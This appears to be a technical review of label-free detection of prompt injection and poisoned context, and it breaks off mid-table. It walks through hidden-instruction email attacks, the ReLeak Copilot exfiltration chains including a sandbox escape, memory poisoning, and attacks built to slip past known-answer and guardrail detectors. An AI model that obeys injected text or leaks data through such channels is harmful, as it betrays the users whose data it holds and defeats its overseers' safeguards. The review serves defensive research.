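# Detecting prompt injection and poisoned context without labelled examples

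## Attacks through the context and what detecting them without labels means

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its assigned task. The text can also arrive outside the chat window, because an assistant that summarises email, searches a document store or browses the web reads text written by strangers, any of whom may have included instructions for the model. A related attack, context poisoning, plants manipulated content in something the model will read later, such as a company's files or the assistant's own saved notes. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, has kept injection through outside content at the top of its list for language-model applications for three years.

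The obvious way to catch such text is to collect thousands of known attacks, label them, and train a classifier to tell them from ordinary text, as with spam filters. A label-free detector works without that collection, starting from ordinary inputs, a few attacks that its builder made up, or no examples at all. It looks for a disturbance that an injection causes in the text or in the model's internal computation or behaviour.

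### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, called its context. A deployed assistant's software builds the context by joining text from several sources end to end. It includes the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the assistant's job and its limits, and the user's request. It also includes memories, which are notes the assistant saved in earlier sessions, and passages from a document store. If the assistant can call tools, such as a function that fetches unread mail, the software appends whatever each tool returns. An untrusted span is a stretch of the context that came from a source an attacker could have written to.

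The software does mark the joints. Special tokens show where the system prompt ends and the user's turn begins, and developers often add a line declaring that what follows is only data. But these marks are more tokens in the same sequence, and the same layers process all of it. At each layer the model holds a vector of numbers for every token, the token's hidden state. Components called attention heads decide how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. In the standard design, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

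$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the head computes from the two hidden states. The weights are positive and add up to one. No term in the formula records who wrote token $j$. Authorship can matter only if training has taught the model to represent it in the hidden states.

A database can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so that the name never runs as a command. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model has to infer from meaning and surrounding text whether a sentence is material to work on or an instruction to carry out. Training gives models some sense of the difference, but it is a matter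 of degree. Ye and colleagues, cited in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), trained small classifiers on hidden states to measure how strongly a model represents a piece of text as the user's own words. Across 1,000 sampled injections into an agent, the attack success rate rose from 2% where that measure was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

### An email assistant on two mornings

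Take an office worker whose email assistant has three tools: it can read the mailbox, save a draft and send a message. Every morning the worker asks it to summarise the day's unread emails and draft a reply to each. (The request comes from an example that He and colleagues use.)

On Monday there are three unread emails, one from a colleague who wants to move a meeting, one from a client with a question, and one from a supplier with an invoice. The context at first holds only the system prompt and the request, and the model calls the mailbox tool. The software runs the call and appends the three emails to the context. The model then calls the draft tool three times, and the software appends three confirmations. Finally, the model writes its summary without calling another tool, which ends the run.

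In the notation of He and colleagues, the context at step $t$ is

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

that is, the user's task, the actions so far and the observations so far (whatever the tools returned). The model draws its next action from a distribution that depends on this context, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. The new observation joins the context, and the loop repeats.

On Tuesday everything is the same except that the invoice email contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background, which tells the assistant to find last month's bank statements and send them to an outside address. The worker cannot see the paragraph, but the mailbox tool returns it with the rest of the message. The attacker has changed one observation, $O_1$ into $O_1'$, without altering the request, the system prompt or the model. This changes the context for the next step and may change the action.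 The attack succeeds if the model searches the mailbox for the statements and sends them, but fails if the model drafts three replies and stops, even though the paragraph is in the context in both cases.

The attack on Tuesday is slightly easier to detect because summarising mail and drafting replies never requires the send tool. A subtler paragraph could have the assistant put a wrong account number into the drafted reply to the supplier. Restricting the tools would not stop that attack, because it uses only tools the task needs. The paragraph could also have the assistant add a line to the summary, which requires no tool at all. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a real-world example from the email security company Barracuda, in which a hidden block in an invoice email told the summarising AI to add a fake priority action that changed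 a vendor's payment details. Barracuda's researchers often saw attackers hide such text in HTML comments, invisible styling, Base64 encoding or zero-width characters. Software can strip all of these before the model reads the message, but it cannot strip an instruction written as an ordinary, visible sentence.

The honest emails in Monday's inbox also contain instructions, such as the colleague's request for a new meeting time and the supplier's request for payment. A detector that flagged every imperative would raise false alarms all morning. Sometimes the user gives authority to outside text, for instance by asking the assistant to work through a to-do list in a shared file. He and colleagues exclude such cases from their defence's guarantees, since anyone who can edit the file can then add a task without any trickery. An injection is therefore hard to define by its grammar, and is better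 defined as text that steers the model towards something the user never authorised.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and poisoned stores

In a direct injection, the attacker puts the text into the user's turn, typically by typing it. The email attack is indirect because the text reaches the model in content from an outside source. An indirect attacker usually does not know the user's request or what defences are running, and cannot watch the session, so they write text that should work across many tasks and systems.

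Poisoned memory can take effect long after the attack. Suppose that Tuesday's paragraph had told the assistant to save a note giving a new bank account for the supplier. The worker could delete the email that afternoon, but the note would remain. Weeks later, the assistant would retrieve it in response to an innocent request, like any other saved note. A false fact is enough, even if the note contains no instruction. In August 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot that combined malicious links with lasting memory poisoning, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft has since patched it. A month earlier, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory.

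### ReLeak: three leaks from one inbox

The best-documented recent case is *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which disclosed three ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. It was published on December 3, 2026 by Cato AI Labs, the research arm of a network security company. An attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, and the victim did not have to open it, click a link or approve anything (Pixel Magazine, *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos*, 2026). The attack worked once the victim asked Copilot an ordinary question, because Copilot searched the mailbox to answer it and pulled the attacker's message into its context.

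The three chains differ only in how the data got out. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes them:

- Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image, and Microsoft's Bing service passed the data to the attacker's server when it fetched the image.
- Copilot saved an Office or PDF file with a link that carried the data, and the data left when Microsoft's background processing accessed the file.
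- Copilot ran Python code that escaped the network restrictions on its sandbox and sent the data straight out. Microsoft rated this flaw critical.

Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, and Microsoft patched the last of them on November 15. Cato knows of no customers affected by the flaws.

Copilot already had protections against injected instructions, but by Cato's account they blocked none of the three chains. The same researchers, then at Aim Security, had found a similar flaw, EchoLeak, in January 2025 and published it that June, after Microsoft had dealt with it, as SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* called EchoLeak a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison argues that a system is exposed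 whenever it combines private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out, and an email assistant's job gives it the first two.

### Access and measures

The information a detector can use depends on the defender's access to the model. With white-box access, the defender can read the model's hidden states and attention weights, which is realistic for anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. With black-box access, the defender sees only the model's inputs and outputs, as most customers of commercial models do. A black-box defender can still run the model again on a changed input, but each extra run takes more compute.

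Most detectors produce a score, and the defender picks the threshold above which the detector flags an input. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. When attacks are rare, even a low rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose one email in 10,000 carries an injection, and a detector catches every injection with a false positive rate of 1%. It then raises about 100 false alarms for each real attack.

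AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random clean input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable, because AUROC averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal with the defence in place.

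### Present, recognised, obeyed

On Tuesday morning, a detector might pick up any of three separate facts. The injection is present if the white paragraph is in the context. The model recognises it if the model's internal state or output marks the paragraph as suspicious. The model obeys it if it sends out the bank statements. Papers on detection often report a single figure without specifying which of the three it measures.

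Gupta and Tembey tested detection separately on injections that models followed and injections they resisted. They ran 2,000 injections on each of two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and had another model judge whether each response materially did what the attacker wanted. Quoting the injection or warning about it did not count. Qwen followed 800 of the injections and Gemma followed 569. Gupta and Tembey then measured how well five white-box methods distinguished each group from the same 1,000 clean inputs. The table gives the AUROCs.

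| Method | What it reads | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, resisted | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Hidden state of the last prompt token | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | Concepts the model is poised to put into words | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention leaving the user's instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probes | How far the text resembles a system prompt internally | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
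| Exposure probe | Hidden states just before the answer | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-lens detect failed attacks better than successful ones, and on Gemma, J-lens is close to chance on the successful ones. The other three methods detect successful attacks better, with Attention Tracker showing the largest difference on both models. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for a model both to register and to refuse, so methods that detect an injection's presence, or the model's recognition of it, work best on the least dangerous attacks. A subtle injection may leave a weaker trace of presence or recognition while drawing the model's attention away from the user's request.

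The exposure probe fits this explanation badly. Dong and colleagues trained it to detect whether an injection was present in the latest tool result, yet it still ranks the obeyed attacks higher. The experiment also covers only two fairly small models and one prompt layout, and the experimenters had reworked some of the successful attacks until they succeeded. Only the broad outline of the gap between the three events looks solid, and the reason for the gap is still a guess.

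A model can also recognize an injection and still fail to resist it. In another experiment by Dong and colleagues, on the smaller model Qwen3-8B, the exposure probe flagged 634 turns that did contain an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly noted the risk but then failed to act defensively.

### Why labels are scarce

Real injections are hard to collect as training data. Cato reports that it knows of no victims among Microsoft's customers. A company that logs its own traffic may wait a long time for a real injection and will not necessarily notice it. Published reports give little indication of how common attacks are. Barracuda, for example, did not say how widespread the campaign it reported was. Labels for whether a model obeyed an injection are even harder to get, because someone has to run the model and judge its response, and the label applies only to that model.

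Attacks also change. He and colleagues found that many defences held attack success near zero against familiar templates, which contain explicit commands to disregard the model's instructions, but gave limited protection against injections written to look like part of a routine workflow. One that read like a company's onboarding policy got past PromptArmor, which prompts a language model to look for injections. PromptArmor needs no labelled training set, so removing the labels is not enough to ensure that a detector catches unfamiliar attacks. A detector that was never trained on attacks can still depend on fixed assumptions about what they look like.

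Another problem with a collected set of attacks is that it differs from clean data in ways unrelated to the attacks. Gupta and Tembey cite Fomin (2026), who found that classifiers on hidden states partly learn which dataset an example came from and do much worse on datasets absent from training. In a case study from the same year, Li, Fan and Zhuang could explain one detector's high score by shortcuts such as the length and position of the text.

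### Four levels of supervision

Detectors differ in how many examples they need, and it helps to sort them into four levels.

**No data.** In a known-answer test, the defender makes up a random secret string and asks a model to repeat it while ignoring the suspect text. If the model doesn't repeat the string, the text has probably hijacked it. The defender needs no sample emails, clean or malicious. This level covers the plain test, but not every detector built on it. DataSentinel, for example, fine-tunes the checking model on clean inputs and specially crafted attacks, as Choudhary and colleagues describe.

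A defender can build a detector from clean examples alone by running a few thousand ordinary emails through the model and recording the hidden state of the last token at one layer. These hidden states form the clean reference set. A new email raises an alarm if its hidden state is farther from the set's average than 99% of the clean ones were. The detector measures only how unusual an email is, so a legitimate email in a language the office has never used may set it off.

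**Clean examples plus synthetic attacks.** Attention Tracker, by Hung and colleagues (2025), uses synthetic attacks only to find the attention heads whose attention shifts away from the user's instruction when an injection appears. It then monitors those heads. These heads may suit only the kind of attack the builder thought of.

**Labelled attacks.** PIShield (Zou et al., 2025) trains a linear classifier to separate clean prompts from injected ones, and the labelled examples determine the boundary between them.

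Label-free detection covers the first three levels, and detectors trained on labelled attacks serve as the comparison. The distinction between synthetic and labelled attacks is slightly blurred, because a builder who invents enough attacks ends up with a labelled training set.

Testing what a detector can catch requires known attacks, even if the detector was built without any. Researchers mostly take these attacks from three public benchmarks.

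AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), simulates an agent that works with email, banking, travel and chat tools, with injections placed in the tools' results. Its 97 user tasks and 629 security cases measure whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attacker's goal is achieved.

BIPIA, by Yi and colleagues (2023), puts injections in emails, web pages, tables, code and articles that a model must summarise or answer questions about. It evaluates the text the model writes, not actions taken with tools.

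*INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. A direct-harm attack succeeds when the agent calls the harmful tool, while a data-theft attack succeeds only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it away.

InjecAgent's size slightly overstates its variety, since its roughly thousand cases contain 62 distinct attacks, and GPT-4 wrote the first drafts of most of them. Zhan and colleagues also exclude malformed responses from their main attack success rate, which makes it higher than it would be if they counted all attempts.

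## Perplexity, embeddings and prompted judges as screens on the text

The simplest way to look for an injection is to check the suspect text itself before the assistant's model reads it. This requires only black-box access, so a company can put such a screen in front of any commercial model. The screens in this section measure how predictable the text is, measure how far its meaning has moved from a clean version, or ask another language model whether the text contains an injection.

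### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity summarises how well it predicted a whole text $W$ of $n$ tokens. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(W) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

The expression inside the exponential is the average negative log-probability per token, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units). A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. The scoring model can be a small open model unrelated to the assistant.

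An email of 200 tokens with an average loss of 3 nats per token has a perplexity of $e^3$, or about 20. If an attacker appends 20 tokens of gibberish at 9 nats each, the average over all 220 tokens rises to $(600 + 180)/220 \approx 3.55$ nats and the perplexity to about 35, which plenty of legitimate emails would also reach. Scoring the email in windows of 20 tokens works much better, because the window with the gibberish has a perplexity of $e^9$, or about 8,100. But if the attacker instead appends 20 tokens of ordinary English at 3 nats each, every score stays at about 20.

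*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both versions of the perplexity filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. An optimiser searched for a 20-token suffix that made the model comply, and the suffixes it found were gibberish. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so they needed no examples of the attack. On five models, at most 1% of the attack prompts got through.

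On average, the whole-text filter wrongly flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter about 9%, with a high of 16% on one model. Jain and colleagues concluded that dropping one legitimate request in ten would be untenable. They also added low perplexity to the optimiser's objective. The resulting suffixes nearly always passed the whole-text filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and they were about as effective as no suffix.

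That was encouraging in 2023, because the optimisers of the time could not find text that was both fluent and effective. People and language models can both write such text easily. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind put a perplexity filter in front of Gemini 2.0 and ran three automated attacks that tried to extract private data. The attacks succeeded 65%, 98% and 99.8% of the time. Versions tuned against the filter succeeded 62% to 75% of the time, so tuning brought no clear gain, presumably because most of the untuned text was already readable. One printed example ends in a string of unrelated words, but the long readable paragraph before it would dilute a whole-text score, as in the arithmetic above.

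Poisoned document stores give similar results. The attack in *Someone Hid It* (2026) alters a single document in a collection of around 50,000. This raised the altered document's perplexity, but never above the highest value among unaltered documents, and most altered documents ranked below the top 100. A defender who deleted the 100 documents with the highest perplexity would therefore probably miss the poisoned one and lose 100 clean documents.

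*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) compared 100 malicious documents with 100 clean ones, using the old model GPT-2 to score them. The malicious text had higher perplexity until the experimenters repeated it within the document. Language models predict repeated text very well, so the perplexity fell to 14.4, below the clean average. (A windowed filter might still catch the first copy, which is as unpredictable as before.)

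Perplexity is hard to use as a screen because ordinary texts differ so much from each other. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that any fixed threshold would give many false positives or false negatives, and recommended perplexity only alongside other defences. It is still a sensible check for machine-made gibberish because it takes little compute.

### Embedding drift

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, proposed to detect injections by how far they move this vector. For a suspect email $x$, a clean counterpart $x'$ and an encoder $f$, the drift is

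$$\mathrm{Drift}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{f(x)\cdot f(x')}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(x')\rVert}$$

This is zero when the two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge.

Sekar and colleagues took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public collection of emails that people wrote to attack an email assistant in a Microsoft challenge. They used GPT-3.5 to remove the malicious part of each email and keep the rest. This gave them about 86,000 pairs of an injected email and its clean version, and they generated an equal number of pairs in which both texts were clean. They fine-tuned four encoders on about 12,000 of these pairs, labelling the clean pairs as similar and the injected pairs as not similar.

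To set the threshold, the method fits two bell curves to the drift scores, one for clean pairs and one for injected pairs, and starts from the point where the weighted curves cross. It then adjusts that point to keep estimated false positives under 3% and the share of flagged pairs near 50%. On 51,603 test pairs, the four encoders reached accuracies between 90.8% and 95.6%, with reported false positive rates of 1.7% to 5.5%. However, half of the test pairs were clean, so the reported accuracy and recall imply false positive rates between 0.3% and 4.1%, which differ from the reported rates for every encoder.

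Despite its name, the method needs labelled examples of the attack. Sekar and colleagues themselves describe it as "zero-shot after the fine tuning of the encoder", and that fine-tuning uses thousands of labelled attacks from the same collection as the test. The method therefore belongs with the detectors trained on labelled attacks. The 50% target also relies on outside knowledge, since half of the test pairs were injected. In a mailbox where one email in 10,000 carries an injection, a 50% target makes no sense, and the two bell curves would probably split the legitimate emails into two groups.

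The drift score also requires a clean counterpart, which a mail server doesn't have for a message that has just arrived. A language model could write one, but it would have to find the injection first, which would leave little need for the drift score.

The paper's sample pairs also raise doubts about what the encoders learned. In four of the five, the "clean" version still contains a request to send an email to the same outside address, and the rewrite mostly removed odd punctuation, fake system markers and scrambled text. An encoder trained on such pairs may learn to detect strange formatting and miss the same request when it is politely worded.

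### Prompted judges

A defender can also prompt a language model to judge whether a text contains an injection, which requires no training. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known version, also removes the injection. Each tool result first goes to a guardrail model, which runs separately from the agent but may be the same underlying model. The guardrail outputs whether the text contains an injected prompt and, if so, a copy of it. Because the copy often differs slightly in spacing or punctuation, the software searches the original for the same words in the same order, allowing any characters between them, and deletes the match. The agent then continues with the remaining text.

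Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with a GPT-4.1 agent and four standard attack templates. Without a defence, at least one template succeeded for 54.5% of attack goals. The table shows the results with different guardrails.

| Guardrail model | Clean tool results flagged | Injected results missed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.84% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% |
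| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% |

GPT-4.1 works well as a guardrail even though the attacks hijack the same model, because recognising an injection is a different task from resisting it and the guardrail is prompted only to recognise injections. The wording of that prompt can matter a lot. GPT-3.5 had not learned the term "prompt injection", and it missed 60% of the attacks when the prompt didn't define it.

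The judge model's size also affects its accuracy. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model flagged 63% of clean results, and with step-by-step reasoning it instead missed 76% of attacks. The 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors in either mode. Shi and colleagues also ran an automated attack that revised its templates to get past PromptArmor, and it succeeded only 0.34% of the time.

All four templates in the main test are conspicuous, though, with open commands to disregard earlier instructions or fake system headings. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, ran PromptArmor at its default settings on 13 datasets of question answering, summarising, retrieval and coding, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the model under attack. The injected tasks were things a real attacker might want, such as a phishing link or a false notice that the user's subscription had expired. PromptArmor did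 far worse:

- With stock override phrases around the injected task, attack success fell only from 72% to 58%.
- With the bare task and no such phrases, it fell from 56% to 50%.
- When another language model rewrote the injection to look like a natural part of the document, and revised it after each failure, attack success was 92%, against 99% without a defence.

On clean inputs PromptArmor did no harm, and the model's average score on its real tasks stayed at 74%.

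On agent benchmarks, Geng and colleagues found nearly the reverse. PromptArmor cut attack success from 42% to 6% on AgentDojo, but the agent's score on the user's tasks fell from 52% to 38%. On AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo, attack success fell from 40% to 1% and the task score from 56% to 6%. AgentDyn deliberately includes helpful instructions from third parties, and a judge that deletes them removes guidance the agent needs. The deletion step may lower the score further, since a pattern that allows any characters between words can match more than the injection. Shi and colleagues, however, found that the GPT-4.1 guardrail raised task completion under attack on AgentDojo from 64% to 72%. The two experiments used different agents and probably different guardrails, so it is hard to say which result an operator should expect.

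Images seem harder for a prompted judge. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, as a baseline for its trained detector. Gemini scored an F1 of 0.54 on images that carried jailbreaks or injections. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

None of these guardrails is a current model, and those in Shi and colleagues' test date from mid-2025 or earlier. A judge from late 2026 would very likely miss fewer of the attacks that a careful reader could spot, but how much that helps depends on how many attacks are of that kind.

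### Instructions that belong in the text

Text screens work best on injections that are worded differently from ordinary text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested hand-written pattern rules on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of those that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones without such keywords. Another of Munirathinam's detectors looks for a sudden change of writing style within a document. It had a perfect F1 on a synthetic benchmark that Munirathinam built, but an F1 of zero on 50 new business documents, where it caught none of the 30 injections. The injection that He and colleagues got past PromptArmor is also hard for text screens to catch, because it is written like a company's onboarding policy and so is fluent, on topic and phrased like thousands of honest sentences.

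Better models can narrow this gap but not close it. Suppose the supplier from the email example writes that it has changed banks and asks customers to use a new account number. Real suppliers send such notices, and a fraudster can send the same one word for word. A screen that takes only the text as input must give both emails the same score. Telling them apart requires information from outside the text, such as the sender's identity or the account number already on file.

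The user's request is one such piece of outside information. Shi and colleagues suggest the guardrail can compare an instruction with the user's task and flag a mismatch. That should catch the paragraph asking for bank statements, since the worker asked only for summaries and replies. The comparison helps much less when the user's task is to follow instructions in the outside text, as with the shared to-do list.

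*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against injections that an optimiser model kept rewriting. Against PIGuard, a classifier trained on labelled attacks, the injections succeeded 17% of the time when the user's request spelled out the action and all its details. They succeeded 54% of the time when the request left the action to outside content, because the injection can then look like ordinary data. The paper also tested DRIFT, which limits an agent's tools and has a language model judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. DRIFT held attack success to 9% or less on the three main models. But on Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 70% to 46%, though the tool limits may account for some of that loss.

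Some attacks contain no instructions to detect. Geng and colleagues planted false statements in documents that a model used to answer questions. The attack worked 81% of the time without a defence and 82% of the time with PromptArmor.

Deleting suspicious text can also remove content that the task needs, and attack success rates do not measure this loss. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* that manuals and legal texts contain instructions too, which a translator has to keep but a summariser may drop. To measure the loss, they hid questions in documents so that a model's output would show whether it obeyed the question, treated it as data or ignored it. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a text, and the hidden question asks which state Stanford is in. A model that obeys answers "California", one that treats the question as data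 adds Stanford to its list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, settings and defences, none of them a prompted judge, on 1,168 such examples. No combination both rarely obeyed the hidden text and rarely ignored it. Llama 3.3 70B almost never ignored the hidden text but obeyed it about half the time. With a defence called SecAlign, which trains the model to disregard injected instructions, it obeyed less than 1% of the time but ignored the hidden text in 29% of cases. Among newer commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the hidden text in 15% of cases and ignored it in 32%. Hermon and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on how much harm a hijack would do in a given deployment compared with a lost sentence. Losing a sentence is usually the less harmful mistake for an assistant that can send money, but a contract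 translator needs to keep nearly every sentence.

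## Known-answer tests, canary words and output filters

A simpler kind of check searches for an exact string that the defender chose or already knows. Ordinary software can do this because the search does not require interpreting the text. The string can be part of a test question, a marker hidden in the system prompt, or a password that must never leave the system.

### The known-answer test

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, trace the known-answer test, in which a model has to repeat a secret string while ignoring suspect text, to a 2022 post by the developer Yohei Nakajima. The software runs the test on each untrusted span before the assistant reads it. Call the random key $k$ (seven letters, for example), the test instruction $s_k$, the suspect text $x$ and the detection model $g$, and let $\|$ mean joining two texts end to end. The software flags $x$ when the key is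 missing from the detection model's output:

$$k \notin g(s_k \,\|\, x)$$

In the email example, the supplier's invoice on Monday contains nothing that would distract the detection model, so the model repeats the key and the software passes the email on. On Tuesday the invoice's hidden paragraph contains a request for last month's bank statements. A model that is easily distracted starts on that task and never repeats the key, so the software flags the email. The test detects the paragraph through the same weakness that would have let the paragraph hijack the assistant. Starting on the task does no harm, because the detection model needs no tools. An attacker has almost no chance of guessing the key, since there are about eight billion strings of seven letters.

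The test can only catch text that stops the detection model from repeating the key. It can miss a false account number with no instruction around it, because the model can still repeat the key. A legitimate email that asks for something may distract the model and cause a false alarm, and Liu and colleagues warn that their own version of the test can flag harmless instructions.

The test's accuracy depends heavily on the detection model, and published results for the plain version range from flagging nothing to flagging everything. Liu and colleagues measured false positive rates of 1% to 10% on seven short language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising. Choudhary and colleagues used the same seven tasks, but their untuned Mistral-7B flagged between 79% and 100% of clean texts. Their version of Mistral had no instruction training, which may be why it so often failed to repeat the key.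 In one setting of *PromptSleuth* (2025), the test flagged no clean text and missed every attack. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tried the test on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, and it flagged all of them, clean or not.

The test also works poorly with a model that sticks too closely to the defender's instruction. Liu and colleagues ran it with two models that other researchers had trained to resist injections. Neither flagged any clean text, but they missed 99% and 95% of a set of attacks tuned to evade the test. About one in twenty of the missed attacks still hijacked the same model during its real task, because a model can resist an injection under one instruction and follow it under another. The plain test will probably get weaker as models get better at ignoring injected text.

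### DataSentinel

DataSentinel gets around this by fine-tuning the detection model to be easier to distract. Liu and colleagues set up the training as a game between a simulated attacker and the defender. Let $f$ be the assistant's model, $u$ its assigned instruction, $x'$ a text with an injection in it and $y$ the output the attacker wants. The loss $\ell(a, \cdot)$ is small when a model is likely to output $a$. The attacker searches for the $x'$ that maximises

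$$-\,\ell\big(k,\, g(s_k \,\|\, x')\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\ell\big(y,\, f(u \,\|\, x')\big)$$

The first term rewards text that leaves the detection model repeating the key, and the second rewards text that makes the assistant do the attacker's task. The defender then adjusts $g$ to minimise

$$-\,\overline{\ell\big(k,\, g(s_k \,\|\, x')\big)} \;+\; \beta\,\overline{\ell\big(k,\, g(s_k \,\|\, x)\big)}$$

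where the bars stand for averages over the training texts. This makes the key less likely after an injected text and more likely after a clean one. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 1 in the main experiments.

Liu and colleagues trained the detection model on 500 summarising tasks. In each of three rounds, they picked one as the injected task, appended it to the texts of the other 499, and used an optimiser to search for a short string to put between each text and the injected task. They then updated the model on the result. Training took about three hours on one graphics card and cost 90 cents at rental prices.

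The three rounds produce about 1,500 texts labelled as injected, so DataSentinel is no longer label-free, even though nobody had to collect real attacks.

On the seven short tasks, the fine-tuned model flagged at most 1% of clean texts. It missed no attacks for most pairs of assigned and injected tasks, and at most 7% for any pair. A check took 1.6 seconds, while the assistant took 15.3 seconds to answer. Liu and colleagues also wrote attacks aimed at DataSentinel itself. It missed 87% of these attacks when the assigned and injected tasks were both sentiment analysis, and at most 6% for any other pair. An attacker who wants a different answer to the same question can add misleading data, without an instruction that would distract the detection model. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) had reported a similar but smaller weakness in the plain test. When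 the assigned task was detecting hate speech, the test missed 11% of attacks that injected the same task and at most 4% of the others.

DataSentinel does much worse on long documents. In the *LongPIBench* experiment, which had 100 synthetic documents of each kind, it flagged 54% of clean code reviews, 77% of clean email threads and nearly all clean résumés and research papers. It also missed 14% of the attacks in email threads. The cause is unclear, though fine-tuning on short passages may contribute. A defender could split the document into short segments and test each one, but false alarms would add up. If each segment has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a clean document of 40 segments has a 33% chance of at least one.

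### Why injected text can return the key

An attack gets past the test whenever the key appears in the output. Choudhary and colleagues point out that this can happen in two ways. The detection model may obey the test despite the injection, with probability $e_1$. Or it may obey the injection, with probability $e_2$, and obeying the injection may itself produce the key. The miss rate is

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = e_1 + e_2 \cdot I$$

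where $I$ is 1 if following the injected instruction outputs the key and 0 if it does not.

An ordinary injection is unrelated to the key, so $I$ is 0 and the miss rate is $e_1$. But the key and the suspect text share one context, so an injected instruction can refer to the key. An attacker who knows how the test works, even without knowing the key, can write text that makes the model return the key during the test and hijacks the assistant during its real task. In that case $I$ is 1, and the miss rate rises to $e_1 + e_2$.

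DataSentinel's fine-tuning lowers $e_1$ by teaching the model to abandon the test when it finds another instruction. This also raises $e_2$, because abandoning the test usually means obeying the injection. A detection model that obeyed every injection would catch all ordinary attacks but miss all attacks of this second kind. The defender cannot move the key out of the context, since the model has to read it to repeat it.

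To see how often this happens, Choudhary and colleagues first ran the published DataSentinel model with 500 random keys. In 94.8% of cases, it returned both the key and a marker word that the injected text had asked for, so it was almost certainly obeying the injection. They then tested full attacks, with 600 injected texts for each of seven tasks. DataSentinel caught 1.3% of the attacks when the injected task was hate speech detection. Its highest detection rate was 53.5%, for summarising, the task it had been fine-tuned on.

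The table compares DataSentinel with the untuned Mistral-7B. Each task is the assigned one in the figures for clean texts and the injected one in the figures for missed attacks.

| Task | Clean texts flagged, untuned | Clean texts flagged, DataSentinel | Key-returning attacks missed, untuned | Key-returning attacks missed, DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
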